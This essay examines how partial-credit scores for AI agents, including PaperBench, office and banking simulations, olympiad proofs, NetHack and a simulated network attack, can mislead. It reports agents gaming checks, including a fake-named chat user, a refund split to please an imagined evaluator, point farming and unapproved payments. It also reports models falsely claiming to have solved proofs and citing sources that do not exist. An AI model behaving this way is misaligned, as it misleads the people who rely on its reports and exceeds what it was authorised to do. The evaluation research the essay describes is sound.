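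Agents had up to 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%, while the other four models scored 6.0% or less. Many agents stopped early, so the researchers also tried a version that could not end the task and was prompted to work step by step. This reversed the order of the top two, raising o1 to 24.4% and lowering Claude to 16.1%. People who had a PhD in machine learning, or were studying for one, made three attempts at each of a few papers. Their best attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same papers.

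The scores by type of criterion look very different from the totals:

| | Code | Execution | Results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| o1, up to 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Judging from Claude's total, the code criteria carry somewhat more than half of the weight. If so, Claude earned about 20 of its 21 points from them. An agent can earn these points with code that never runs, and the models of the time mostly did. The total also makes o1 look closer to the human researchers than it was. Given 36 hours, o1 reached about 60% of their total but only about a sixth of their score for matching results. These ratios are rough because the human figures cover only three papers.

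The code criteria alone are not a very good substitute for the full test, even as a cheaper option. PaperBench Code-Dev grades only the code and doesn't run it. For o1, scores on this version had a correlation of 0.48 with full scores, so they explained about 23% of the variation in full scores. That is low, given that code also makes up most of the full score.

These results also give little idea of how soon agents will be able to replicate a paper. No model matched more than 1.4% of the results, so scores on the most important criteria were still so close to zero that they gave little information about progress. A forecaster would have had to rely on the code scores, with little evidence of how often code that scores well produces matching results.

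### Can a language model do the grading?

Grading one PaperBench attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, at about $66 per attempt. They compared its grades with human grades on attempts at five papers. The model had an F1 score of 0.83, while random grading scored 0.49. F1 reaches 1 only if the grader passes no bad work and fails no good work.

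The grader was least reliable on code, which accounted for most of the points. Its F1 score was 0.72 on code, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on result criteria. Judging code without running it is harder than checking a results file against a paper. If the errors are random, many will cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but if the grader tends to pass code that merely looks right, agents that write a lot of plausible code will score too high.

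Even graders that agree on most criteria can rank close models differently. On Bank-World, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts and agreed on about 97% of the criteria that needed a model's judgment. But in the tasks with a simulated colleague, Opus had the highest mean score when Sol graded (0.538, against 0.510 for Gemini), and Gemini had the highest when Opus graded (0.571, against 0.566 for Opus). Both graders were also among the models under test. Rupawalla notes that models may favour their own work, although this comparison can't show whether they did. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the open-ended checkpoints and was also the best agent at launch. Simple programs graded most of the checkpoints, which limits the problem.

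Other evaluators have tried to limit how much of the score depends on model graders, or to check those graders against people. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judgments account for 11.5% of the total score, and the evaluators first test each grading prompt on correct answers and on wrong answers that look similar. *AgencyBench* (2026) compared its model graders with four human experts on 50 tasks and reports a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

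### Are the weights arbitrary?

Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. They weight each criterion by its importance to the paper, which they say need not match its difficulty. Xu and colleagues also meant their points to reflect importance, but they gave the build step in the JanusGraph task more points because it requires an awkward workaround.

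An important step isn't always a hard one. Weights based on importance may suit an employer who wants to know how much useful work an agent did. Judging how close an agent is to finishing requires knowing how hard the remaining steps are, and an important step that every agent passes doesn't help with that. Human judgments of difficulty may also be wrong for agents. In the simulated company, agents did better on software tasks than on administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. An evaluator can avoid some guesswork by basing weights on data, as one measure of progress in the game NetHack does with records of human play.

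The choice of weights probably affects the size of the scores more than the rankings. If PaperBench gave equal weight to code, execution and results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about 13% instead of 21%, and the best human attempts about 34% instead of 41%. Claude would still be ahead of o1 in the main test. o1 would lead only if code had less than about a fifth of the weight.

*AgencyBench* counts a task as passed when the agent gets 60% of the points. Its pass rate therefore isn't a solve rate in the sense used here, and it could change a lot if the pass mark were 50% or 80%.

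### Training agents to collect easy points

A more serious objection is that an agent trained on checklist scores may learn to collect easy points and neglect the task. Developers can train an agent by rewarding higher-scoring attempts, and a checklist score is convenient for this because failed attempts can still earn points. Suppose an agent has time either to write another piece of code, with a 90% chance of gaining 5 points, or to fix the main experiment, with a 10% chance of gaining 25. The first option is worth 4.5 points on average and the second 2.5, so training on this score would favour the first, even though only the second could lead to a replication.

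Two incidents make this worry plausible. In a trial run of Rupawalla's benchmark, Gemini considered refunding a customer with a single credit of $204. It reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one", and posted $121 and $83 instead. No such rule existed, though the customer lost nothing. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't find the right person to ask on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to the name it was looking for. These are single cases, and neither paper traces them to training on partial credit. But they show agents trying to satisfy an imagined check or faking a step, which a badly written checklist could reward.

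Checklists also have loopholes. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but an agent can get credit for a driving route if the grading program checks only the points along the way. The benchmark's developers looked for such loopholes by reading attempts at the tasks and having coding agents write tests designed to exploit the scoring. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in PaperBench because it has so many criteria.

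### Mandatory items, and reporting both scores

One remedy is to make the essential criteria mandatory. In one Bank-World task, the agent has to divide $40,000 in cash among three partners, taking into account the other assets each receives. Fifteen attempts used the right asset values and paid out exactly $40,000, but gave one partner $165 too much. An ordinary checklist would have awarded points for the values and the total, but Bank-World gave these attempts zero. It also gave zero to all 41 attempts in which an agent made a payment without approval or for an amount different from the one approved.

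However, zeros bring back the floor effect. In 173 of the 800 attempts at single assignments, the agent made the right main decision but didn't complete the required actions, and it scored the same as an agent that got everything wrong. On one task, all 32 attempts by the four models scored zero because they failed the same check on how much money was available for suppliers, so a developer training agents on that task would have nothing to reward.

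*SimuVerity* (2026), which asks agents to build engineering models in the simulation program Simulink, has the same difficulty. A run that fails its mandatory check scores zero on every dimension of quality, and the two weakest of the six systems scored 5.0 and 1.6 out of 100. The benchmark keeps some of the information that the zeros remove by also reporting how many runs reached each stage. Across all systems, 84% of runs delivered a file, 69% delivered one that ran, and 48% passed the mandatory check.

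The completion bonus in TheAgentCompany is milder, since a failed attempt keeps half the value of its points. But in training, the bonus would only matter once the agent sometimes finished a task. Until then, the agent would still gain most from the easy checkpoints.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026) uses a narrower rule in its tests of web agents. Each criterion can have prerequisites, and it fails if any of them fails. Starace and colleagues suggest adding such links to PaperBench, whose rubrics don't specify which criteria depend on which. That would make the rubrics more coherent, but it wouldn't do much about the easy points, because agents can earn those on early steps without getting any further. Prerequisites could also penalise an agent that reached the goal in a way the evaluator hadn't thought of. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids this by checking only the final state of the computer, in no fixed order.

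The simplest remedy is to publish the solve rate next to the graded score. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), a test of agents on everyday workflows, reports both, and three models that tie at 53.3% on its pass rate have different completion scores. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* page also lists both measures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. Publishing both lets readers see when partial credit is rising and the solve rate isn't, and it would have prevented the confusion between 72.6% and 20.6%. It doesn't remove the incentive in training, where the agent still learns from whatever reward the developer chooses. Where there is room, a breakdown of the score is better still. PaperBench's split by type of criterion shows that the agent matched less than 1% of the results, which readers couldn't tell from its total of 21.0%.

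## Points for incomplete mathematical proofs

Mathematics competitions give partial credit more strictly than checklists, which can reward an agent for easy work that brings it no closer to finishing. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for students under 20, contestants write proofs for six problems over two days. Each proof earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum total is 42. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for high-school students, has the same format.

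### An uneven scale

Evan Chen, who helped grade the IMO in 2024 and 2025, describes the process in a blog post signed vEnhance (2025), *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Before the exam, the organisers set a marking scheme for each problem, which lists typical kinds of progress and what each is worth. An earlier guide for contestants, Chen (2020), *Remarks on English*, gives the unwritten scale behind most such schemes:

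| Points | What the attempt contains |
|---|---|
| 7 | A solution |
| 6 | A solution with a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
| 5 | A solution with a small gap or mistake away from the main argument |
| 2 | A lot of real progress |
| 1 | Some significant progress |
| 0 | Special cases or routine work, however long |

The marker first decides whether the attempt has all the main ideas. If it does, the marker subtracts points from the maximum of 7, and if it doesn't, the marker adds points from 0. Scores of 3 and 4 are therefore rare, and a score of 1 doesn't mean that the contestant got a seventh of the way to a solution. A contestant with a total of 6 could have solved one problem with a small mistake, or earned one point on each of six problems without coming close to solving any of them.

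Olympiad markers withhold most of the points until the contestant has passed the bottleneck, roughly the opposite of the bottleneck task described earlier, where an agent got 71% of the credit without the step that mattered. Nearly all failed Olympiad attempts therefore score between 0 and 2, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, uses a more generous scale, on which a fundamental logical failure can still earn 0.25 out of 1.

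The IMO traditionally gives no points for some kinds of progress. A geometry problem can often be turned into a long calculation with coordinates, but a contestant who starts the calculation and doesn't finish gets no credit. vEnhance defends this with two imaginary students. Alice sees that the calculation is too ugly to finish in time and drops it, while Bob writes five pages before giving up. Giving Bob points would reward the worse decision, and coaches would have to train students to write out such set-ups for the points. Developers who train agents on checklist scores face much the same problem.

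### Eleven models on the 2025 USAMO

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing language models on the USAMO within hours of the problems' release in March 2025, so the first models tested could not have learned the solutions in training. Each model made four attempts at each problem. The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Each judge marked three problems, so two judges marked each solution.

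The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own from solutions on a mathematics forum. Problem 1 asks for a proof that if an odd number *n* is large enough, every digit of *n*^*k* written in base 2*n* is greater than a given number *d*. The judges gave 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rearranging the formula so that it is easy to bound, 2 for the bound itself, and 1 for completing the argument. The rearrangement is the main idea, and an attempt without it would normally earn only 1 point.

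| Model | Tested | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Total out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Later | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | Later | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | Later | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19% |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | First round | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First round | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4% |
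| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First round | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4% |
| QwQ | First round | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3% |
| o1-pro | First round | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini | First round | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2% |

All six models in the first round scored below 5% before rounding, and none of their 144 attempts earned full marks. Partial credit did little to separate them. Petrov and colleagues tested whether the ranking could be due to chance and found no reliable order. The later models scored higher, although the judges could no longer mark them fully anonymously. The top four models earned about 97% of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points on any of the other four problems.

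The judges also recorded the first error in each failed solution. Most were logical errors, such as a step that didn't follow. o3-mini often labeled steps trivial when the proof depended on them. Many other attempts used a wrong approach from the start, and a model tended to repeat the same one in all four of its attempts. Algebra mistakes were uncommon except in the original DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited sources that the judges could not find. Almost every attempt included a claim to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

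Some of these errors leave a model much closer to a solution than others. A model that has the right argument but skips a justification may need only a little more care, while one with the wrong approach has to start again. Both proofs can score 0 or 1 points.

### From 35 points to 42

Four months after the USAMO, two unreleased systems reached gold-medal level at the IMO, which only 67 of the 630 human contestants achieved. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points, and that official IMO graders had marked the solutions. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI didn't enter the competition and ran its own evaluation on the problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's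 conditions, which were two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access.

*MathArena* (2025), from a project that tests models on new competitions, reports that the top public models scored slightly under 40% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the two unreleased systems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model released before the contest.

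In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) in The Straits Times. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Both AI scores are the companies' own claims, though Xiaohongshu says it submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. The investor Deedy Das said four other models also scored the full 42 points when he gave them the problems, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents marked those solutions.

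None of these headline scores includes partial credit, so counting solved problems would have given the same information. Google DeepMind's earlier systems scored 28 in 2024 by solving four problems, and the later scores of 35 and 42 correspond to five and six solved problems.

### Did the spring scores give any warning?

The first results in March 2025 gave little reason to expect 35 points in July. The points may have carried little information, the tests may have left out the strongest systems, progress may have been fast, or all three may be true.

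The points seem to have carried little information beyond the number of solved problems. On Problem 4, for example, the eleven models earned roughly 66 points in 44 attempts. Nearly all of those points came from the nine correct attempts, which earned close to 7 points each. The graded score did not rise noticeably until models began to solve the problem.

The totals also vary with the attempt and the marker. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) included the same six problems in a benchmark that human experts marked. o3 scored 22% in Petrov and colleagues' test and 52% in this one, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30% and 0%. Some of the difference is chance, because Luong and colleagues graded only one attempt per problem. But DeepSeek-R1's zero is surprising, since it earned full marks on Problem 1 in all four attempts in Petrov and colleagues'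 test. The set-up or the strictness of the marking probably differed too.

Reading the failed proofs may have been more useful than adding up their marks. Epoch AI's essay reports that its writer saw much of what a solution needed in the attempts of models like o3-mini in March, and that he wrote at the time that minor improvements could probably get them to a solution. Deep Think later solved one of the problems he had in mind. o3-mini had the lowest score of all eleven models, so the marks didn't reflect what he had noticed. This is one person's account of his own successful forecast, but it fits the judges' remark that o3-mini often skipped steps.

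There is also good evidence that the strongest systems were missing from the test. Google DeepMind had reached 28 points at the IMO the summer before, though with specialised systems that worked in formal mathematical languages. The benchmark by Luong and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest comparison between released models and the system that won gold. It has 30 basic problems and 30 advanced ones, and 18 of the advanced problems are new:

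| System | Basic | Advanced | New problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 29.0% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (released) | 83.8% | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 89.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

On the advanced problems, the gold-medal system scored 28 points more than the released version of Deep Think and 48 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, which came out after the IMO, was still far behind. However the proofs were marked, an evaluator limited to public models would therefore have underestimated what developers could already do.

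The table also shows that easier problems help distinguish weaker models. DeepSeek-R1 scores well above Claude Opus 4 on the basic set, but both score close to zero on the advanced set, even with partial credit. The two versions of Deep Think, which are near the top, score nearly the same on the basic set and differ more on the advanced set.

Progress was fast even among released models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which shares some authors with "Proof or Bluff?", lists results for seven models on the 2026 USAMO. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, and the weakest model scored 44.6%. A year earlier, the first six models tested had all scored below 5%. The two exams may differ in difficulty, but probably not by nearly enough to explain the increase.

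The improvement during spring 2025 is harder to judge because solutions to the 2025 problems were online by then. In Luong and colleagues' benchmark, Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on these problems but only 11.1% on the new ones, which suggests that it had seen solutions to the older set. The gold-medal system scored 69.0% and 61.1%, a much smaller gap. The two papers also disagree about when Gemini 2.5 Pro was released. Petrov and colleagues say it was available before the problems became public, while "Beyond Benchmarks" says that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. The tested version has the date 25 March in its name, so it probably came out shortly after the contest.

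Fast progress and untested systems explain most of the surprise in July. Better marking of the same models could hardly have led anyone to expect 35 points. The most useful warning in the marks was the rise from under 5% to between 19% and 30% in later models. Testing new models as they appeared revealed this rise, and counting solved problems would have shown it too.

### Do automatic marks agree with human ones?

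Early attempts to mark proofs with language models went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave far too many points. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9. An evaluator in March who used only o3-mini as a marker would have concluded that models were nearly halfway to full marks. The third model, o4-mini, was closer to the judges overall but favoured solutions by OpenAI models, and gave o1-pro 12.8 points when the judges had given it 1.2.

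Luong and colleagues report much better agreement. Their automatic marker uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. These are correlations between averages over 30 problems, so errors on single proofs partly cancel out.

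Single proofs are harder to mark. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories (correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect) without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the human experts 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even with the reference solution and guidelines, the automatic marker most often confused incorrect proofs with partly correct ones. These are the worst errors for tracking progress on unsolved problems, because most attempts at those problems are either incorrect or partly correct.

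"Beyond Benchmarks" used three models to mark proofs for the 2026 USAMO and normally took the lowest mark. If the marks were too far apart, the models first saw one another's assessments and marked the proof again. Human review barely changed the results. Claude Opus 4.6's score, for example, went from 46.4% to 47.0%. A single marker was less reliable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given Claude Opus 4.6 66.1%. The human review was not fully independent, because the reviewers saw the models' explanations and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the models had found all the relevant flaws.

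When most proofs fail, a high rate of agreement with human verdicts can also be weak evidence that a marker judges proofs well. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof needs at least 6 points out of 7 to pass, and about 30% do. A marker that failed every proof without reading it would agree with the human verdict 71.5% of the time on the paper's main sample.

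Human markers also disagree, especially about whether a proof's logic is flawed. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several people grade the same answers to 43 research-level questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Both were yes-or-no judgments, so two people answering at random would agree about half the time.

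## NetHack: progress weighted by how often human players went on to win

Points for a proof or an office task depend on someone's judgment of what each part is worth. For the computer game NetHack, researchers instead based the weights on records of how human players' games ended.

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. The player descends through more than 50 levels, fetches the Amulet of Yendor and returns to the surface, which players call ascending. Each game generates a new dungeon, and dying ends the game permanently. Winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and people usually need years to become good enough to do it. NetHack Scoreboard lists 40,941 wins in 9,154,365 recorded games, or about 0.4%.

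As of October 2026, no language model is known to have won NetHack. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* says that no non-human agent ever has, but a hand-written program reportedly won in 2015.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games, including NetHack. In three of the easier games, a model scored 100 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Every model would have scored zero on NetHack under that rule, so the benchmark needed a way to score games that the models always lost.

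### From human games to a score

Paglieri and colleagues started from a large set of human games. For each game, they recorded the dungeon levels the player reached, the character's experience levels (which rise mainly through killing monsters), and whether the player won. They then calculated how often players who had reached a given dungeon level went on to win, and did the same for each experience level. An agent gets the higher of the two percentages for the levels it reached:

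*score* = max(*D*(deepest dungeon level), *E*(highest experience level)),

where *D* and *E* are the human win frequencies. By definition, the starting levels are worth 0% and ascending is worth 100%. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, dungeon levels run from 1 to 50 and experience levels from 1 to 30.

Cupial's *NetHack Progression Metric* gives the example of a character at dungeon level 15, worth 30%, and experience level 12, worth 33%. The character scores 33%, the higher of the two. The launch results imply a value near the bottom of the scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.48% over five games when it also saw images, with a standard error of 0.48. The mean and standard error can be equal only if a single game scored above zero, so that game must have scored about 2.4%.

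| Point reached | Score |
|---|---|
| Start of the game | 0% |
| Dungeon level 3 and experience level 4 | About 2.4% |
| Dungeon level 15 | 30% |
| Experience level 12 | 33% |
| Ascension | 100% |

This method avoids the arbitrary weights of a checklist. Almost every winner passes through all the main dungeon levels, so the value of a level is the number of wins divided by the number of games that reached it. Levels that few players reach are therefore worth a lot. If 0.44% of games end in a win and level 15 has a value of 30%, about 1.5% of games reach level 15. This estimate is rough because the 0.44% and the 30% come from different sets of games.

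The method also handles bottlenecks well, if they are bottlenecks for humans too. In the five-step bottleneck task described earlier, an attempt that passed the four easy steps got 80% of the credit. With weights of this kind it would get 1%, the chance of passing the last step. The evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which step is hard, because they can see in the records where people fail.

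### The average score is higher than the win rate

Each value is a probability of winning, but the average of these values is higher than the actual win rate, even for the players whose games supplied the weights. In the even five-step task, an agent with a 50% chance at each step has a solve rate of 3%. If its own success frequencies set the weights, an attempt that fails at the first step scores 0, and one that fails after one, two, three or four steps scores 6%, 12.5%, 25% or 50%. A success scores 100%. The average over many attempts is 9.4%, three times the solve rate.

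This happens because a failed attempt keeps the score for the furthest point it reached. A NetHack agent with an average score of 5% shouldn't be expected to win one game in twenty, even if it plays exactly like a human.

### Players who run downstairs

Agents may also play quite differently from humans. A human who reaches level 10 has often gained experience and collected good equipment along the way, and these help win the rest of the game. An agent that heads straight for the stairs can get to the same depth with neither. Here is an invented set of 1,000 human games that reached level 10:

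| How they got there | Games | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built up the character first | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Ran downstairs | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| All games | 1,000 | 97 | 9.7% |

Any agent that reaches level 10 scores at least 9.7%. If it ran downstairs, its chance of winning is probably closer to 1%, so the score is about ten times too high. For an agent that prepared carefully, the score may be three times too low. The error for runners is larger when few humans play that way. If only 10 of the 1,000 games were played by runners, level 10 would be worth about 30%, thirty times a runner's chance of winning.

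An agent could therefore raise its score by learning to run deeper into the dungeon, with little or no gain in its chance of winning. Taking the higher of the two percentages makes this easier, because an agent that gets deep isn't penalized for having a weak character. One remedy would be to count only human games that reached a similar depth at a similar experience level. However, few humans may have reached dungeon level 10 with a beginner's character, and experience level doesn't reflect equipment.

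Language models also have an unusual mix of knowledge and skill. In the BALROG tests, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, even though it correctly described this as very dangerous when asked. A human who knows as much about the game would probably make that mistake less often. Evaluators could measure the frequencies on the agent itself instead of on humans, as Google DeepMind does with its milestones, but in NetHack they can't do this until some agents win.

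### The older in-game score

Despite these problems, weighting progress by how often human players went on to win is clearly better than using NetHack's own points. The game awards points for things such as killing monsters, collecting gold, identifying objects and eating. Winners finish with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so the total is a poor measure of how near a player is to winning.

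An agent can also easily raise the total without making progress. New monsters keep appearing on every level, so it can stay on the easy levels and kill them for points. ICLR Blogposts describes agents that do this, and notes that an agent that maximised points perfectly would never win, because it could always earn more by playing on. Human players often kill as few monsters as they can, because a higher experience level brings more dangerous ones. The BALROG measure is therefore flawed too, as it gives credit for experience levels that some good players try to avoid.

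The post proposes counting the map squares an agent has seen, a total that is finite and rewards exploring new levels. It objects to the BALROG measure mainly because that measure changes too rarely to be a good training reward, although Cupial's software includes a version of the game for that purpose.

In-game points can still be useful for training agents to play the start of the game. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for gaining points, and the models learned to go deeper into the dungeon. The paper also reports the BALROG measure, because a higher score doesn't always mean a better chance of winning. This difference probably matters more once an agent can survive long enough to gain points without making progress.

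### From 1.57% to 40.8%

When BALROG launched in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, averaging 1.57%. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists GPT-4o at 0.37%. Seven of the thirteen models tested without images scored exactly zero, so even the graded score had a floor effect.

Later averages on the leaderboard rose slowly at first. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMem*, list these, usually from five games each:

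| Model | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7% | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | 2.6% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 3.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its successor, but the difference may well be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's large standard error would be consistent with four games at about 4% and one at about 20%. Progress scores rise steeply with dungeon depth, so one good game can greatly raise the average of five.

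*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single game on the leaderboard is by GPT-6 Astra, at 20.61%. That was the best of five games, so the model's average must be at least 4.1%, but could be much higher. Judging from Cupial's example, the game ended before dungeon level 15 and experience level 12.

Fox and colleagues got higher scores from GPT-5.6 by giving it coding tools and a complete log of its play, which it could search with programs. Ten agents each played five games, keeping their logs from one game to the next. The best first game scored 25.66%, and the highest score in any game was 40.8%. The agents' best scores averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for agents without the log.

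A human who got that far would have won about two times in five. There are several reasons to doubt that the agent was nearly as likely to win. Its games all used the same seed, the number from which NetHack generates a dungeon, so what it learned in one game could help it directly in the next. The human weights come from ordinary games, where players can't replay a dungeon. The 40.8% score is also the best of 50 games. Finally, Fox and colleagues stopped each game after 20,000 actions, and many winning games take longer than that.

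The agents' five games totaled roughly 24,000 actions, or about 5,000 per game. Games this short could result from a strategy of running downstairs or from dying early. Publishing dungeon level and experience level separately would help distinguish these explanations.

The BALROG measure has at least shown improvement while the solve rate stayed at zero. Until an agent wins, no one can know whether the measure gives early notice of a win. Even then, the score may not accurately predict the chance of winning for agents that don't play like humans.

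### Help from the software around the model

The log in Fox and colleagues' test is one way the software connecting a model to a game can help the model. This software controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which actions it can choose, so changing it can raise the score a lot even if the model stays the same.

Cupiał and colleagues measured this by having 14 models play both with basic commands, such as moving a step or kicking, and with 78 ready-made programs that could explore a level, fight a monster or escape from danger. The programs raised the average BALROG score from 0.69% to 1.98%, a bigger difference than the gap between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5 on the leaderboard. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with the programs and in 3% without them.

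Memory had a similar effect in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, scored zero with the usual short history of observations. It scored 0.42% when it could keep notes in files, and 1.57% after Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten the note-keeping software. Training a copy of the model to manage the notes raised this to 1.85%, close to the 2.0% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored with the standard software. A reader who saw only these last two scores could conclude that the models were about equally good at NetHack.

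### Pokémon badges

The same problem affects the Pokémon games Red and Blue, where AI developers have reported progress as the number of gym badges won. A player earns eight badges by beating gym leaders, then has to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Red. In May, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue in a run by an independent developer.

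The two models played with different software. Anthropic gave Claude the screen image, a basic memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around the screen. Gemini's software also supplied information from the game's memory and a map of the areas it had explored, and it let Gemini call on helper agents to plan routes and solve puzzles. Navigation is a large part of these games, so a map and a route planner could account for several badges. We therefore can't tell from the badge counts how much of Gemini's lead was due to the model.

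Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes a September 2026 run in which Jev, which isn't a language model and can only pick from a list of options, finished the game in under a week. Claude Opus 5 followed the game log and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, and the software's list of changes grew to 474 entries. Another developer first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and that version "never left Pallet Town", the town where the game begins. The same model won either no badges or all eight, depending on the software. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more general model, still hadn't finished Red on Anthropic's public stream in January 2026.

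Weights from human games wouldn't help much in Pokémon. Losing a battle slows the player down but doesn't end the game, so the share of players with three badges who go on to finish mostly depends on how many lose interest.

A pass/fail score gives full marks to any completed game, regardless of the difficulty setting or how much help the agents had. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* compares three runs that ended with killing the Ender Dragon, the final boss of Minecraft. Four Gemini 4 Argon agents did it on Easy difficulty, writing their own programs on top of a library that located blocks and creatures for them. A single Claude Opus 5 agent did it on Normal with 37 ready-made tools, and another system did it in Peaceful mode on a fixed speedrun seed.

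## Counting steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

The simplest graded score is a count of the steps an agent finishes in a fixed order, each worth the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses this score for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and ends when the agent controls the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

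The network has about 20 machines, and its designers built a route through it. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI usually gives each recent model ten runs, then reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs reached the end. Both figures come from the same unaided runs, so they are easier to compare with each other than Cybench's subtask and whole-challenge scores are.

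### The record in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 runs, the first model to finish any. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), citing AISI, had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and the May post doesn't explain the difference.

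In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Four closed models had finished the attack by then, and the best two had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 runs.

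### What an average of 22 steps consists of

Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. The three finished runs contributed four fifths of the rise from 16 to 22, and there may have been no run that ended near step 22.

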